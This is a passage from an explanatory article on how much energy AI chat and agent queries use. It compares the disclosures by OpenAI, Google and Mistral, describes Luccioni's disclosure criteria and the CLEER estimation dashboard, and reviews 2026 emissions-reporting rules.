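Coding agents are probably the more important case, because people increasingly use them for everyday work. An agent calls the model many times for each instruction as it reads files, writes code and tests it. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed logs of his own use in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, posted in August 2026. Over eight weeks, he typed 1,138 prompts into Anthropic's Claude Code, which made more than 14,000 calls to the model and processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that each prompt used about 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290. The central estimate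 is about 440 times Altman's figure, and is enough energy to charge an iPhone ten times.

Hausfather knows his token counts exactly, but he has to guess the energy per token because Anthropic doesn't publish it. About 96 per cent of the tokens were text the model had already processed and was rereading from stored results. He assumes that rereading a token takes 10 per cent of the energy of processing a new one, mainly because Anthropic charges 10 per cent of the price. He also uses agents more heavily than most people. He estimates that his median session uses about 600 watt-hours, while another user, Simon Couch, estimated 41 watt-hours for his. Hausfather accepts the published chat figures as "basically right" but thinks they describe a shrinking share of AI use.

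Research on larger groups of tasks supports his explanation, if not his exact number. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat with several exchanges. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub's Copilot coding agent, where the median call to the model includes 68,000 tokens of context, compared with 750 to 1,050 for chat. About 63,000 of those are stored from earlier calls, but the remaining 5,000 or so are still roughly five to seven times as many as in a typical chat prompt. An agent may make dozens of such calls for one task.

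An agent can use less than 150 watt-hours. *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3 watt-hours for a failed attempt at a software task by a small model running on a consumer device. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), energy use generally rose from a direct query to one agent, then two, then four. Energy use depends more on the model and the number of steps than on the number of prompts.

A small number of agent tasks could therefore raise ChatGPT's average a lot. If one query in 440 used 150 watt-hours and the rest used 0.34, the mean would be about 0.68, twice Altman's figure, while the median would stay at 0.34.

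## What would a credible disclosure contain, and has anyone published one?

A credible disclosure would name the model, define the query, explain what the company measured and how, and give the service's energy use both in total and per query. No major AI company has published all of this. Google and Mistral came closer than OpenAI in the summer of 2025, but Google didn't name its models and Mistral didn't report energy. Luccioni's group now publishes estimates for people who need figures the companies haven't released.

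### What Luccioni asks for

The requirements below come from the Hugging Face post in which Luccioni and Alves da Costa graded the three companies, and from the recommendations she and her colleagues make in *Misinformation by Omission*. Luccioni has not set out her demands in a single checklist.

- The name of the model, because energy use varies so much between models.
- A definition of the query, with the length of the input and the reply, and whether it involves text, images or video.
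- The system boundary, including whether the figure covers idle servers and cooling.
- The method, including the hardware and the margin of error.
- Energy, water and carbon together. Energy is the easiest of these to compare between models, but the damage comes from emissions and water use.
- Location-based emissions, which count the actual mix of power on the local grid.
- Total use, because a figure for one query says nothing about how many there are.
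- Outside verification, so that customers don't have to take a company's word about its own product.

The boundary is hard to settle even for a company that wants to be open, because training doesn't divide naturally into queries. If a model answers a billion queries before its owner retires it, each query's share of the training is ten times what it would be after ten billion, and nobody knows the final number in advance. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues warn in an Amazon paper, *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, that such choices can change the reported emissions per request by an order of magnitude.

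Location matters just as much for carbon. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) puts a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 at about 0.4 grams of carbon dioxide in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas, on identical hardware. Berget AI is a Swedish provider that gains from the comparison, but the direction of the result is not surprising. Under market-based accounting, the alternative to location-based accounting, a company can subtract clean power bought through contracts or certificates, so servers in Texas could appear almost as clean as servers in Sweden. This gives companies credit for paying for clean power, but Luccioni and colleagues want location-based figures to be mandatory because they think certificates let companies under-report their electricity's emissions.

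Companies often justify secrecy by citing competition. Luccioni and colleagues answer that food producers list their ingredients and still compete. The comparison isn't perfect, because an energy figure for a named model would help rivals work out its size and running cost. Epoch AI's calculation estimates energy from model size, and a competitor could reverse it. But an outside auditor could check the details without publishing them, and competition doesn't explain why OpenAI can't say whether its figure includes cooling.

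### Energy per query and total energy

Energy per query is an intensity metric, which measures impact per unit of service. Luccioni and Alves da Costa argue in their Hugging Face post that publishing an intensity without the total misleads people, because the intensity can fall while the total rises.

The authors assume 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts use 850 megawatt-hours a day, which gives the authors' total of about 310 gigawatt-hours a year. If OpenAI halved the energy per prompt and people sent four times as many prompts, the company could truthfully announce a 50 per cent improvement while its electricity use doubled to 620 gigawatt-hours a year.

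The calculation works only if 0.34 is a mean, because a total based on a median could be far too low. The 2.5 billion is also an outside estimate, which is part of the authors' complaint.

They add a reason specific to climate change. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, and warming rises roughly in line with the cumulative amount, so total tonnes matter rather than grams per query. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for counting company emissions, likewise requires totals and makes ratios optional.

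Their examples are weaker than the argument. They write that publishing an intensity alone can lead to fines, but their cases are a British ban on easyJet advertisements and a lawsuit against the oil company TotalEnergies. EasyJet was advertising itself as the "lowest-emissions" airline, whereas Altman did not claim that ChatGPT was greener than its rivals.

They also compare Google's 33-fold cut in energy per Gemini prompt with a rise of at least 51 per cent in the company's emissions since 2019. But the cut took place over one year, while the emissions rose over several and cover everything Google does. They estimate that Gemini uses 35,040 megawatt-hours a year, which works out at one prompt a day from each of 400 million monthly visitors and is about 0.1 per cent of the electricity Google used in 2024. (Their water total, 17 million litres, should be about 38 million; they seem to have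 used Google's lower figure of 0.12 millilitres per prompt.) So the example doesn't show that growth in Gemini's use has cancelled out its efficiency gains. Google could settle the question by publishing the number of prompts.

Luccioni and Alves da Costa accept that figures per query are still useful for comparing models and managing improvements. Someone choosing between two models for the same job needs to know how much energy each uses per job. Total use would be a bad guide, because a popular service can use more electricity than an obscure one and still be more efficient. Developers also need more detail than an annual total gives. Google, for example, attributes a 23-fold improvement to its models and a 1.4-fold improvement to keeping its machines busier.

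### How Google and Mistral measured

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google metered the machines that serve Gemini. For each model behind the app, Google totalled the electricity its machines drew over a day or more, including idle time, added the data centre's overhead, and divided the result by the number of prompts.

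This gave a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in May 2025. The AI chips account for 0.14 of that, the host servers' processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines and data-centre overhead for 0.02 each. The calculation excludes training, the user's device and the internet connection between that device and the data centre.

Elsworth and colleagues also give a figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which counts only the energy used by the chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. The Hugging Face post describes it as the energy for the chips alone, but across all the data centres the chips use 0.14 watt-hours. The 0.10 figure is meant to resemble a laboratory benchmark, and the gap between it and 0.24 shows how much a company could shrink its figure by choosing what to count and where to measure it.

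To get its "median" figure, Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and publishes the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Long prompts to that model raise the figure, but prompts to a more demanding model may not affect it. Google doesn't name the model or say how long its typical prompt and reply are, so its figure has some of the same gaps as Altman's.

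Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is market-based, but the paper gives enough information to calculate a location-based one. In 2024 Google's electricity emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour based on the local grids, and 94 grams after the company subtracted its clean-power purchases. At the higher rate, 0.24 watt-hours produces about 0.083 grams. Adding the paper's 0.010 grams for hardware gives roughly 0.09, three times what Google reported. The water figure of 0.26 millilitres covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use.

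Google calculated its figure by dividing electricity use by the number of prompts, but it did not publish a total. Outsiders also cannot check the result, because every author works at Google and, as Luccioni and Alves da Costa note, no public tool measures the energy use of Google's custom chips (TPUs).

Mistral instead commissioned a life-cycle assessment, which counts a product's environmental impacts starting with the making of its hardware. It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the study. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumes 45 millilitres of water. The company also reports that training its Mistral Large 2 model and 18 months of use together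 emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water.

Mistral doesn't report energy use, and readers can't calculate it from the carbon figure. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the reply would have used 3.3 watt-hours on a grid that emits 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 11.4 on one that emits 100. The true figure would be lower on either grid, because the 1.14 grams also includes emissions from making servers. Mistral calls the study a first approximation and says it had to estimate the impact of making GPUs because no reliable inventory exists.

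| Requirement | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Not named | Not named | Mistral Large 2 |
| Query | "Average" | Median text prompt, length not given | 400-token text reply, input length not given |
| Boundary | Not given | Servers, idle machines and overhead | Electricity and hardware manufacture |
| Method | Not given | Described in detail | Life-cycle assessment, described briefly |
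| Energy | 0.34 Wh | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Carbon | Not given | 0.03 g, market-based | 1.14 g, location-based |
| Water | 0.32 mL, boundary not given | 0.26 mL, on site only | 45 mL, including upstream use |
| Total | Not given | Not given | Carbon and water, training and use combined |
| Outside review | None | None | Two consultancies |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but that doesn't mean Le Chat is 38 times as polluting. Putting Google's figure on a location basis cuts the ratio to about 12. The remaining difference could come from Mistral's broader count of hardware, a longer reply, a less efficient model or a more carbon-intensive grid, and neither company gives enough detail to separate these.

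Luccioni and Alves da Costa grade Mistral (B) above Google (B-minus), which is debatable. Mistral has the advantages of an outside review and a named model, but only Google's disclosure can be compared with Altman's 0.34 watt-hours. Luccioni and Alves da Costa also mark Mistral down for not reporting cumulative use. That is a little harsh because Mistral gives a combined total, although the total doesn't show how much came from people using the model.

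Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors, agrees with Luccioni about Altman's figure. Elsworth and colleagues at Google write that the figure can't be compared with other estimates because Altman didn't explain what it includes or how it was calculated.

### Measuring open models and estimating closed ones

Luccioni's AI Energy Score covers models that can run on a standard test machine. By April 2025, two months after its launch, it had ranked 166 models on ten tasks, such as summarizing text and generating images, according to Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* (2025). Each model gets one to five stars for its GPU energy use compared with others doing the same task. Hugging Face scores text generators separately in three size classes, so a large model with five stars may well use more energy than a small one with two.

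The test handles one request at a time, which keeps conditions equal. Elsworth and colleagues object that commercial services process many requests together and so probably use less energy for each. The scores are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how much energy a company's servers use.

Companies could submit closed models through a secure process, but none had done so by April 2025. Hugging Face responded by urging business customers to put pressure on their suppliers, and it provided contract language that could put a supplier in breach for withholding energy data.

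On 29 September 2026, Luccioni's Sustainable AI Group released a dashboard that uses a method called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The group ran more than 20 open models on known hardware, in over 2,400 tests covering 425 million tokens, and varied conditions such as the number of requests handled at once. For each closed model, CLEER looks for the open models that perform most like it and uses their measured power to estimate the closed model's energy per token. Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that the match depends on speed and stresses that the result is an estimate, not a measurement.

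The group found that:

- for the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold
- for the same model, a typical agentic session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one over 100 times as much
- in about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model has the higher estimated energy use
- newer models are not noticeably more efficient than older ones

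The 27-fold difference is between sessions, which can contain many messages, so multiplying Altman's 0.34 watt-hours by 27 doesn't give the energy for an agent's task. The difference does support the case for defining "query", since one average covering both kinds of use wouldn't describe either accurately.

Matching by speed has the same weakness as Jegham and colleagues' method, since a slower model doesn't necessarily use more energy. CLEER's tests under different conditions should help show how wide the uncertainty is, but they can't reveal which conditions OpenAI uses. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* also gives every model the same number of tokens, which allows a clean comparison of energy per token but understates the energy per answer for models that write long answers.

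Google's models need a separate method because the group can't measure TPUs. That method starts from Google's published chip energy, so the Gemini estimates can't serve as an independent check on Google. In October, Saporiti noted that the newest OpenAI and Google models, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon, were missing from the data.

The carbon estimates depend a lot on the default settings. By default, the dashboard uses 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, for electricity from on-site gas generators, and an overhead factor of 1.45, meaning the data centre draws 1.45 units of electricity for every unit its computers use. Google's 2024 location-based average was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, and its overhead factor is 1.09. For the same computing, the defaults give about two and a half times the electricity emissions that Google's figures would. Gas is a reasonable assumption for some new data centres, and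 users can change both settings, but anyone quoting the carbon figures should say which settings they used.

Luccioni has a commercial interest, since the Sustainable AI Group sells advice on measuring AI's footprint and tested CLEER with companies including Etsy. It also invites customers who need factors for particular models to get in touch. However, the group has published its technical report, data and code. It says a developer's own trustworthy measurements can replace its estimates, so OpenAI could make part of the product unnecessary by publishing better numbers.

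### Disclosure and regulation in late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a method or a newer figure. On the day CLEER came out, Heatmap News reported that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. A month later, Adolf (2026) still quoted 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*.

In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on the industry to disclose its energy, water and land use in full, though he has no power to compel it. "It is time to come clean," he said. By August, according to Raimonde and Maxwell, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a sustainability report or a net-zero emissions target. But both were preparing for a deadline in California. Anthropic had hired a carbon-accounting firm, and OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners.

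California's law, SB 253, applies to companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state. They had until 10 November 2026 to report their Scope 1 emissions, which come from sources they own or control, and their Scope 2 emissions, which come from the energy they buy. Reporting of Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers, was due to follow in 2027. The day before the 2026 deadline, a federal appeals court left the Scope 1 and 2 requirements in place but held that the Scope 3 requirement probably violates the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

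That ruling could affect AI more than most industries. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, and Raimonde and Maxwell had pointed out that the companies might classify emissions from rented data centres as Scope 3. In August, it looked as though doing so could let them put off reporting most of their emissions for a year, but the delay has no end date now that the Scope 3 rule is on hold.

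Even complete filings would not answer Luccioni's questions about ChatGPT. They give emissions for a whole company, and Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that few if any technology companies' reports have a separate line for AI. Readers would also need the number of queries, whether to compare models using a total or to calculate the total from Altman's per-query figure.

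The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive would require OpenAI and Anthropic to report all their emissions by 2029, though the EU has already narrowed and delayed it once. The EU's AI Act comes closer to what Luccioni wants because it deals with individual models. The Decoder reports that developers of general-purpose models must document in detail how much energy the models use. But the Act only requires them to give this documentation to regulators on request, not to publish it.
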